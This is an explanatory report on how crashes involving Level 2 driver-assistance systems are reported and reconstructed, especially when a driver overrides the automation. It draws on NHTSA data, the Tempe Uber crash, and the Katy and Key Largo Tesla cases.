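Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required manufacturers to report certain crashes to the agency. They must report a crash involving a Level 2 car if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a vehicle being towed, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

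Because of the 30-second window, the database includes many crashes in which the driver overrode the system before impact. If a driver brakes 3 seconds before impact and switches the system off, the manufacturer must still report the crash, even though a human was driving at impact. The database also includes crashes with little connection to the system. For example, a crash would qualify if the driver switched the system off, drove manually through two junctions and hit a parked car 25 seconds after switching it off. An entry therefore does not establish that the system was active at impact or that it contributed to the crash.

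The number of reported incidents varies widely by manufacturer. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers reported 99 and 60, and nine reported fewer than 10 each. More than half of new cars from nine other major manufacturers had the equipment for Level 2 by the 2023 model year, so the NTSB doubted that differences between the systems could explain the whole gap.

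Tesla accounts for 85% of the reports in large part because its cars notify the company when they crash. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports and about 74% of all reports. Without the telematics reports, Tesla has about 415 of the roughly 750 that remain, or about 55%. This comparison probably overcorrects, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes from customers or the police anyway. Even 55% is a large share for one company, and it may reflect how many Teslas are on the road, how often their drivers use the system, how well it works, or all of these.

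Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, so the company could easily miss a serious crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator about BlueCruise and the investigator contacted Ford. Ford filed its San Antonio report the day after it found the forum post, which met the deadline because the deadline runs from when a manufacturer learns of a crash.

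Manufacturers that collect little crash data report fewer crashes and so look safer than those that collect more, without breaking any rule. The NTSB has therefore recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that the order covers. Until that happens, comparing manufacturers by their number of reports is close to meaningless.

### Who can read the evidence

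In both cities, the police removed the Ford's airbag module and read the EDR themselves, but they could not read the modules that recorded BlueCruise data. Ford had to decrypt that data, and for the driver monitoring module it also needed the supplier's special tool, which is not on sale. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither the agency nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Both drivers had told officers that the car was driving itself, but the police could not check this independently.

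Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's EDR belong to the owner or lessee, and other people may read them only in listed circumstances, such as safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity. The law protects drivers against casual access to their data, but it does little to help an owner prove that the car was driving itself. The EDR data need not include the automation status, and data that do include it may be in a form that only the manufacturer can read.

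Telematics also depends on the owner's consent. A Ford driver must agree to share data before first using BlueCruise but can withdraw later and keep using the system. Offering that choice is reasonable, since a record of every journey reveals where someone lives and works. But a driver who opts out for privacy may lose the only record that covers more than the last few seconds before a crash.

To limit what a recorder reveals, the UN rule for EDRs leaves out the car's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. Without the time, an EDR file is harder to match with phone records or with a DSSAD's time-stamped flags. In the BlueCruise cases, the NTSB could place the warnings before impact only because both the telematics and the driver monitoring module had stored the time.

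Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, anyone entitled to DSSAD data should be able to retrieve them through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or on a remote server. The car should also display activations and deactivations to the user, but data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. A driver would need those times to show that the system was on when the car crashed.

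The IEEE group warned NHTSA that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete or copy the data. It proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys that the owner and anyone with a legal right of access could use. Giving them access is essential. Encryption protects a record from a thief or a guilty driver, but it does little for an injured person who is suing the manufacturer if only the manufacturer can decrypt the record. Because Ford's data were encrypted, the police had to ask the company for help.

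German law requires the owner of a car with a Level 3 or higher system to arrange for an injured person to receive the stored handover data needed for a claim. The data must be kept for three years after a crash instead of the usual six months. In the United States, an injured person usually has to go through the courts to get data about the automation from the manufacturer.

The American public sees even less. NHTSA publishes most of what manufacturers report, but removes some of the details. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that these redactions limit what outsiders can learn about fatal crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly engaged. Some confidentiality is fair, since a full record could identify a grieving family or reveal how a system works. But whether the system was on, whether it warned the driver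 and whether the driver responded should not count as trade secrets. When the company that holds this evidence is also the defendant, missing data can become a separate dispute, as it did in Benavides v. Tesla.

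## How an override complicates the reconstruction of a crash

Vehicle records can establish much of what happened before a crash, but they seldom establish why. In crash reconstruction, an investigator tries to determine the cause by working backwards from the wreckage, the road and the data. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a report on a Tesla crash, calls this work an "inexact science" that combines physical evidence with the investigator's own expertise. An override makes it even less exact, because the investigator also has to estimate what the car would have done if the person had not intervened.

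### The steps of a reconstruction

Investigators first secure the evidence. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a TRL study for the British transport department, reports that British police call the period straight after a crash the "golden hour". Officers scan the road with lasers, photograph the vehicles and look for nearby cameras. After an override, they also need a record of what the system had detected and planned before the override, and the exact version of its software. The manufacturer's next update may correct a fault, and a car that installs it no longer behaves as it did on the day of the crash. Police often don't know what data a car holds, so they don't know what to ask for.

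The next step is to put the records on the same clock. An event data recorder counts back from the impact, a telematics server uses the time of day, and a shop's security camera may be two minutes fast. An investigator can match two records by finding an event that appears in both, such as a sudden drop in speed, and shifting one record until the event occurs at the same time in each.

After an override, even a small clock error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose one record shows the driver braking 3.4 seconds before impact, and another shows the system switching off 3.6 seconds before. The system appears to have switched off by itself before the driver braked. But if the second record is wrong by 0.3 seconds, the driver may have braked first, and the braking may have switched the system off.

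The investigator then combines all the evidence into one timeline of what the system and the person each did. This can take a lot of detail, as it did after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB built its timeline from the system's data and cameras, and confirmed that data from Volvo's own modules matched Uber's data on the car's movement.

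| Time | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before impact | – | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s before | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | – |
| 1.5 s before | Plans to steer around an unknown object | – |
| 1.2 s before | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for 1 second | – |
| About 1 s before | – | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | – |
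| 0.02 s before | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0.7 s after | – | Brakes |

Uber had designed the one-second pause so that the system could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The operator's steering ended the system's control when the car was about 35 centimetres from the pedestrian. A crash form with a single box for the driving mode at impact would therefore record manual driving, which is accurate but misleading because the system had been in control until just before impact.

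Next the investigator checks the timeline against physical traces and testimony. Tyre marks, damage and the distance a vehicle travelled after impact help to calculate speeds without relying on the car's software. But tyre marks look the same whether the driver or the software applied the brakes, which can mislead investigators, as forensic engineers explain in Claims Journal. If a driver said he had no time to react, an expert could once assume that the car's speed at impact was also its approach speed. Now the car may have braked by itself. A car that hits something at 13 m/s after one second of automatic braking at 8 m/s² was doing 21 m/s beforehand, perhaps well over the speed limit.

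Other evidence also has gaps. Weather can alter or remove marks on the road, as *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) notes, and in parts of the United States official reports omit alcohol-related factors in 30% to 50% of fatal or serious crashes.

The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Recordings can also mislead. The pedestrian becomes visible on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the footage suggests. Anyone relying on the video would underestimate how long the operator had to intervene.

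The investigator tests causes last, by changing one thing and working out what would have followed. In an ordinary crash this is often a physics calculation, such as whether a car travelling at the speed limit could have stopped. After an override, the investigator has to work out what the software would have done in place of the human, which can't be calculated from the laws of motion. Lange, Kelly and colleagues, in *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses of Collisions*, judged conventional reconstruction insufficient for automated vehicles. Arnold and Perren propose that investigators establish which objects the system had detected, where it placed them, and whether this matches the evidence from the scene.

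### The action that never happened

No recorder can store the system's next action if the override prevented it. Drivers cannot check what the system would have done either, even if they guess correctly. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, quotes one driver who took over at a turn: "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Another believed that the car would have corrected itself but didn't want to risk finding out. A third thought that letting go of the wheel would probably have caused an accident.

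Recorded plans only partly help investigators reconstruct a crash. Uber's system had planned to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the car had started to do so before the operator took the wheel. This hardly mattered so close to impact, but two seconds earlier, the answer could have decided the case.

The plan might also have changed if the operator had not taken over. As the pedestrian crossed, Uber's system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its prediction of her path changed too. It planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. If the operator had taken over during those 0.3 seconds, the last recorded plan would have shown the car steering around her, and an investigator might have blamed the operator for interfering.

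### The motive behind an input

A recorder stores how far the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel, but investigators have to infer whether the driver was avoiding something, panicking, using the wrong pedal or trying to hurt someone.

*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026), which describes the rescue of data from a badly damaged airbag module, gives an example of such an inference. The readings, taken every half-second, show a car slowing from 54 to 19 km/h over the last five seconds, with significant steering in the last two. The anti-lock brakes and stability control were working at impact. The paper concludes that the driver braked hard and steered to try to avoid the collision.

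That is probably correct, but the average deceleration was only about 1.9 m/s², around a quarter of what a car can manage on a dry road. So the driver may have been slowing for some ordinary reason and seen the hazard only near the end. In a car with driver assistance, the software might also have done part of the braking.

Pedal and steering data may not show what the driver was avoiding. In an earlier incident involving one of Uber's test cars, an oncoming vehicle entered the car's lane. The operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. To an investigator with only the steering data, it would look as if the operator had just driven into a parked car. The investigator would need camera or sensor data to find the oncoming vehicle.

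Timing can narrow the possible reasons for an override. A driver who brakes half a second after another car cuts in was probably reacting to it. Steady pressure on the accelerator is harder to interpret, because it fits a medical emergency, a pedal error or a deliberate act about equally well. An override on an empty road isn't necessarily strange. The Tesla users often took over because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car with its next maneuver, so investigators won't find a hazard behind every override.

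### When the driver and the system share control

In a partial override, there may be no single answer to who was driving. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use at or before the crash. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have inadvertently switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA studied 55 of these closely and found that in 43, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode the automatic steering by applying force to the wheel.

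For those few seconds, the car was holding its speed and probably nobody was steering it properly. It would be accurate to record either that the driver had overridden the system or that part of it was still active. NHTSA considered the combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design to be the key factor. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other systems the agency tested suspended their steering to let the driver steer and then resumed it.

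Automatic emergency braking further complicates reconstruction because it can act after a driver has overridden everything else, and can also stop acting without the driver realising why. The engineers in Claims Journal drove 2017 Toyota Corollas towards targets at up to 40 km/h and found that the emergency braking sometimes switched off if the driver lifted a foot slightly from the accelerator after the warning. An investigator who didn't know this could blame the sensors for a failure to brake that the driver had unknowingly caused by easing off, probably because it seemed safe.

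An investigator therefore needs separate rows in the timeline for steering, speed and emergency braking. One row marked "automation" will not do.

### The last controller and the cause

People readily blame whoever was in control when a car crashed. After the Katy crash, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said the driver's use of the accelerator suggested that the software was not to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB said the driver had caused the crash. The NTSB had actually said that he overrode the system and that it was still determining the probable cause.

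Suppose a Level 2 car enters a bend much too fast, and the driver grabs the wheel half a second before it leaves the road. She was the last to control the car, but by then nobody could have kept it on the road. Similarly, a driver travelling at motorway speed could switch the system on 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, too late for it to prevent a collision. In both cases, the cause of the crash came before the change of control.

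The phrase "disengaged before impact" can lead readers to make the same mistake. The best-known example comes from NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

The disengagement by itself shows very little, because NHTSA's summary does not give the reason for it in each case. The agency's other findings are much more useful. Where there was video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. So in a typical case, the system was in control and the driver did nothing for nearly all of the time in which either could have prevented the crash. Even full braking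 at 8 m/s² throughout the last second would have slowed the car by only 8 m/s (18 mph).

The finding is also easy to exaggerate. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* described 16 instances of Autopilot giving up control within the last second, but NHTSA gave an average, so Autopilot could have given up control earlier in some of the crashes. The finding doesn't show that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off to escape blame. The federal reporting order covers systems in use within 30 seconds of a crash, so switching off in the last second would not keep a crash out of the count. NHTSA ended the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot because the system's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough.

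A more useful comparison is between the time from override to impact and the time a person would have needed to avoid the crash. Half a second is too short for almost anyone, while ten seconds on a clear road is usually enough unless the car was already in danger.

### A worked example

Suppose a Level 2 car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) is 75 metres from a stopped vehicle and has not begun to brake. The driver swerves and hits a third car in the next lane. A reconstruction of the crash then has to address whether the system would have stopped the car in time if she had not intervened.

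A car travelling at speed v with a steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, that is

30² / (2 × 8) = 56 m

The car would have had 19 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.6 seconds, so the system could have stopped in time if it had begun braking within about 0.6 seconds of her swerve.

If the system had begun after a longer delay t, with the stopped vehicle at distance d, the car would have hit it at a speed of

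√(v² − 2a(d − vt))

With a delay of 1 second, the car has 45 metres left when it begins to brake, and it hits the stopped vehicle at about 13 m/s (30 mph). On a wet road the deceleration might be only 5 m/s², and then the car would hit the vehicle at about 12 m/s even if it braked immediately.

| When the system begins to brake | Dry road, 8 m/s² | Wet road, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Stops with 19 m to spare | Hits at 12 m/s |
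| After 0.6 s | Stops with less than 1 m to spare | Hits at 18 m/s |
| After 1 s | Hits at 13 m/s | Hits at 21 m/s |
| Never | Hits at 30 m/s | Hits at 30 m/s |

The investigator has to decide which row applies, and the override prevented the only event that could have settled it.

The starting distance may be uncertain too. If the recorder took a reading every 0.5 seconds, the car travelled 15 metres between readings, so the driver may have begun to swerve 75 metres from the stopped vehicle or only 60. On a dry road, the system could have waited 0.6 seconds before braking from 75 metres and still stopped in time, but barely 0.1 seconds from 60 metres. If it would have braked 0.3 seconds after the driver began to swerve, the car would have stopped in time from 75 metres but hit the vehicle at about 9 m/s from 60 metres. Readings every 0.1 seconds reduce the uncertainty to 3 metres, and with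 the same delay the car would then have stopped in time from anywhere in that range.

The figure of 8 m/s² is an assumption about the software as well as the road. In Tempe, the police determined that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². But Uber had limited its system to 7 m/s² and did not let the braking increase by more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. A system with those limits would take about 85 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so in the example it could not avoid the stopped vehicle even on a dry road with no delay. A calculation based only on the tyres and road surface would wrongly show that it could have stopped in time. Uber's system was also designed not to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

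### Replaying the software

The most direct way to estimate what the system would have done without the override is to rerun its software on the data the car recorded. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo did this after trained operators took control of its test cars.

The simulation starts from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software and calculates where the car would have gone. Waymo then checks whether the car would ever have overlapped with another road user's recorded position. If so, it replaces that road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checks again.

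The second check is necessary because other people reacted to what really happened. For example, a car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that she isn't going to cross, takes over and drives on. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it. The real driver behind had no reason to brake, but would probably have braked if the car ahead had kept slowing.

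In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators. In simulated replays, more than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact. The simulations predicted 29 contacts, none likely to cause severe injuries. Only a tiny fraction of the disengagements had anything to do with safety, so these results don't show that the operators were usually mistaken. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

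The choice of software version can limit what a reconstruction shows. Waymo used the version that was running in the car at the time. It considered the latest version potentially misleading because its engineers had improved it with lessons from the same disengagements. A manufacturer defending itself in court could use newer software to make a faulty system look safe without altering any data.

Missing data are a harder problem, because once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the software needs views of the road from places where the cameras never were. AI models can now generate such video, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why a convincing result can still be wrong. In one of its examples, a red car comes out of a side street during the recorded drive. When the researchers had a model generate the same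 drive with the camera car accelerating instead, the video was plausible, but the red car did not emerge.

The reason is the evidence the model used. Let H be the recording up to the change of action, F the recording after it, a the alternative action and Y the resulting video. The model was estimating

p(Y | H, a)

which describes what might happen after a history like this one. An investigator wants

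p(Yₐ | H, F)

where Yₐ is what the camera would have recorded on this particular occasion if the car had done a. The two differ because F contains facts, such as the arrival of the red car, that nobody could have known from H. In the worked example, F might show that the stopped vehicle was starting to move off just as the driver swerved.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by projecting the later footage into the new viewpoint and using the model only to fill the gaps. But the filled areas are still guesses, since the space behind a bus could be empty road or hold another car. They could measure the improvement only in a simulator, where they could run the same scene twice, because a real crash happens once and nobody can check the result.

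They also assumed that other road users would not react to the change, which they think is reasonable for about a second. The car in the worked example would take nearly 4 seconds to stop, and the driver behind might or might not brake in that time. Waymo's model includes reactions, but it gives one fixed response to each situation, while real drivers' reactions vary enough to turn a near miss into a collision. A careful investigator would try a range of reaction times and report how often each outcome occurred.

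The result also depends on when the simulation starts. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts its simulations only a minimum reaction time before the failure, because an earlier start could change the whole course of events. But a late start can hide an early mistake. If the system had been following the car ahead too closely for a minute, a replay of the last second would show only that it could not have stopped in time.

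Finally, an outside investigator usually depends on the manufacturer to run the replay. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the playback of its sensor data. Volvo's emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, and Volvo simulated how it would have performed if it had been on. Volvo ran the simulation with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

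Nobody had shown that the 20 variations were equally likely, so this result doesn't mean she had an 85% chance of escaping. Volvo also assumed that its sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The company's obvious interest in the result is a good reason to have someone else repeat the simulation, though it doesn't make the simulation wrong.

An outside expert can test a replay without seeing the source code by asking the manufacturer to start it several seconds before the override. If the simulated car doesn't match the real one up to the override, the expert has little reason to trust the rest of the replay. Arnold and Perren also want proof that nobody altered the data on its way from the car to the investigator.

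For simpler questions, investigators can test a similar car at the scene. The NTSB (2021) did this after a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, to check whether a driver could have engaged parts of Autopilot there. Such a test doesn't rely on the manufacturer's simulation, but it can't recreate a split-second decision.

### Causing a crash and being wrong to intervene

An override can cause a crash and still have been justified by what the driver could reasonably believe at the time.

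Suppose a replay of the worked example shows that on a dry road the system would have begun braking after half a second, so that the swerve caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The driver may still have been right to intervene, because the car was approaching a stopped vehicle at 67 mph and hadn't begun to slow. Her decision to swerve is harder to defend, because braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car with 19 metres to spare. An investigator who says that the override caused the crash should therefore specify whether the comparison is with doing nothing or with braking, since braking might have prevented the crash even if the system would have failed to.

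On the wet road, neither she nor the system could have stopped in time. Without the override there would still have been a crash, but the people in the third car would probably have driven past unharmed. The swerve therefore caused their injuries, though it may also have spared the people in the stopped vehicle. Whether it was justified depends on the risks to each group and on how much of this the driver could see.

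A replay can lead investigators to judge a driver by information she never had. Suppose it shows that the system would have braked after 0.6 seconds and stopped with less than a metre to spare. That is good evidence of what the override caused, but poor evidence that the driver should have waited, because during those 0.6 seconds she could not have told whether the system was about to brake or about to fail.

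## Three crashes in which the driver had intervened

Before fatal crashes in Katy, Texas; Key Largo, Florida; and Tongling, China, the driver had taken some or all control from a Level 2 system. The Katy driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. The Key Largo driver kept a foot on the accelerator for more than a minute while the car steered itself. The Tongling driver braked and steered about a second after the car warned of an obstacle. An investigator could accurately write "driver overrode the system" on all three crash forms, although the drivers had done very different things.

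### Katy: an accelerator pressed to the floor

The Katy driver told officers on the evening of the crash that his Tesla had been on autopilot, according to ABC13's *Woman killed, driver injured after Tesla crashes through Katy-area home, HCSO says* (2026). He had been delivering food with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. He told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6, but he also remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, according to a summary of the affidavit supporting his arrest by the Houston television station KPRC (2026). He said he had then passed out, according to court records described in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*.

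Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, disputed this on X. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* reports that he wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the pedal was still down after the impact. Transport Topics reported that he said the system "wasn't engaged", a stronger claim than the one in his post.

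Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that the driver's story made no sense because the system drives slowly through neighbourhoods, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). But Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, which is very critical of the company, says that the system's most aggressive mode often exceeds the limit by 15 to 30 mph. Even that would be 60 mph at most on a 30 mph street, and the car was doing 73 mph, so the speed alone suggested that a person was pressing the pedal.

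The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July 2026 supports Elluswamy's account of the pedal. It describes the system as both engaged at the time of the crash and manually overridden. Both can be true, because pressing a Tesla's accelerator lets the driver control the speed without switching the system off. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

The affidavit and court records give a more detailed sequence:

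| Stage | What the system did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:02 pm | – | Finished a delivery and walked back to the car normally |
| Approaching a junction | Slowed almost to a stop | Pressed the accelerator, and the car went on |
| Approaching Park Brush Lane | Signalled left and began turning the wheel left | Pressed the accelerator again |
| Immediately afterwards | Unclear: the wheel turned right | Unclear: kept pressing the accelerator |
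| Final seconds | Unclear | Pressed the accelerator to 100%; no braking in the last minute |
| About 8:03 pm | – | Hit a kerb at 73 mph and crashed into the house |

These documents set out the case for prosecuting him, and his lawyers may dispute parts of them. The NTSB report mentions only the end of the street, where traffic has to turn right, but according to the court records, the system had already begun a left turn at an earlier junction. If that is correct, the car would probably never have reached the house had the driver not pressed the pedal.

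Nobody has publicly established who was steering after that. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, had a headline stating that a human was steering, but the NTSB report does not mention the steering controls. Fox 26 Houston reports that the wheel began turning right when the driver pressed the accelerator, but not what turned it. If he turned it firmly, he would have disengaged the whole system and been driving the car himself. If the software aborted the turn because the car was going too fast, it may have continued steering towards the house.

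Electrek argues that the system was steering until the driver cancelled its turn. That is plausible, but the published records don't establish how he cancelled it or whether he meant to. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* also expresses uncertainty about how the system responds to the accelerator, and says that calling the system "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading.

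### What the Katy driver may have intended

Medical tests found no sign that the driver had had a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs. He denied feeling dizzy or unwell, KPRC reports. None of this rules out a brief faint or falling asleep, which may leave no trace by the time a patient reaches hospital. But he had looked alert on video about a minute earlier, so he would have had to lose consciousness within that short time.

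Electrek thinks the driver panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. His foot was probably already on or near the accelerator, he never braked, and he had no obvious reason to want to drive at 73 mph towards a house. He also pressed the pedal increasingly hard, which fits a pedal error. It is less clear why he would have panicked, since the car had been slowing down and making an ordinary turn.

How quickly he pressed the pedal could help show why he pressed it. According to KPRC, investigators describe him steadily increasing the pressure. Fox 26 Houston reports that the pedal reached 100% within six seconds, while Electrek reports that he held it down for about six seconds. A gradual press over six seconds would look more like an attempt to hurry the car along, at least at first, while an immediate stamp would look more like panic. The full pedal trace should show how he pressed it.

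Investigators also found searches on his phone from the previous month, including "tesla fsd too timid". The searches are good evidence that he was impatient with the system and might press the accelerator to speed it up, as he seems to have done at the previous junction, but weak evidence that he wanted to drive at more than twice the speed limit in a cul-de-sac.

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, alleging that he recklessly caused the death of Martha Avila, who was 76. In Texas, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a serious risk, so prosecutors don't have to prove that he meant to hit anyone. But if he believed he was pressing the brake, it would be hard to call the acceleration reckless. Manslaughter carries two to 20 years in prison. In mid-July he was in jail with bail set at $150,000, and his next hearing was due on 10 August, according to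 Covering Katy News.

Avila's family had sued the driver and Tesla on 23 June, Covering Katy News reported. They allege that the car failed to detect the end of the road and stop, and that Tesla's marketing was deceptive. After the arrest, their lawyers said they still wanted to analyse the car's "collision snapshot" themselves. They had good reason to, because a missing snapshot had become a major dispute in the Key Largo case.

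### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

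Unlike the driver in Katy, McGee blamed his own distraction. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking," and told police that he had been using cruise control, had looked down for his phone and had run the stop sign.

The data indicated that the car played a larger part in the crash. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out facts that both sides largely accepted before trial. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes.

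Autopilot combined cruise control with automatic steering, and McGee had overridden only the cruise control, which would not go above 45 mph on that type of road. To go faster, he pressed the accelerator, never by more than 20% of its travel, and the car continued to steer. If he had lifted his foot, the cruise control would have taken over the speed again.

Before the trial, the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also switched off automatic emergency braking. According to Marquette University Law School, the trial evidence showed that it had not, and that the collision warning and automatic steering had also stayed available. McGee had therefore overridden only part of the system. He wanted to go faster than 45 mph and probably did not think about what else the pedal did.

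| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 seconds | An alert on the screen warns that cruise control will not brake |
| 11 seconds | The junction is 1,000 feet away, in clear view |
| 5.8 seconds | The Tahoe comes within 525 feet, the stated range of the collision warning |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborts and displays an alert, without recording a reason |
| 0 seconds | The car hits the Tahoe |

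The times for the junction and the Tahoe are approximate because they assume a steady 62 mph and treat the two as being in the same place.

The alert at 66 seconds was accurate but came about a mile before the junction. McGee also had to remember that keeping his foot on the accelerator would prevent the cruise control from braking. He testified that he thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car, but he also knew that it would not stop at signs or traffic lights and that watching for them was his job. He may therefore have been confused about the danger of hitting a parked car, but that would not excuse missing the stop sign.

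An audible warning at the full 525 feet could have helped a great deal. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average in Liang and colleagues' review, would have had about 85 metres left, and stopping from 62 mph takes about 48 metres at 8 m/s². McGee might have needed longer because he was bent over looking for his phone, but he could have started braking roughly 1.3 seconds later than the average driver and still stopped in time.

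Autopilot aborted when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. A driver who began braking hard one second later would still have hit it at about 49 mph. It is unclear whether McGee could have noticed the abort. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida lists a visual alert at that moment as undisputed, but elsewhere it records that he received no alerts after the one at 66 seconds. McGee told police that he hit the brakes as soon as he sat up, but according to the court's summary, he failed to brake before the impact.

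### The data that Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla can send a package of data called a collision snapshot to the company's servers. The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, asked for the one from McGee's car. According to an April order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla said that it had searched for the numbers identifying the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla said it therefore could not provide the snapshot or an augmented video of the crash.

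An expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The data indicated that the car had sent the snapshot after all, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The company denied hiding it.

Tesla may have made an honest mistake, since a search for the wrong number or in the wrong index would find nothing. But it told the plaintiffs that the car never sent the data, when it knew only that its search had failed. Without the recovered snapshot, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show that the car had detected the Tahoe and given no warning.

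The same problem could arise in Katy. Investigators there downloaded the airbag module's data and the camera footage with the driver's consent, so they did not have to rely entirely on Tesla for the pedal position. The family's lawyers want the snapshot because it may show what the car detected and planned, and perhaps why the wheel turned right.

### The verdict and the appeal

McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, so the trial concerned only Tesla. Fortune (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. She wrote that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails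 to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she also thought drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot where it was unsafe and did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla's system recorded all this without seriously restricting him. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one audible warning away from another.

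Tesla argued that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company blamed a distracted driver who was speeding and overriding the system. The plaintiffs' own experts had conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. One of them had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash.

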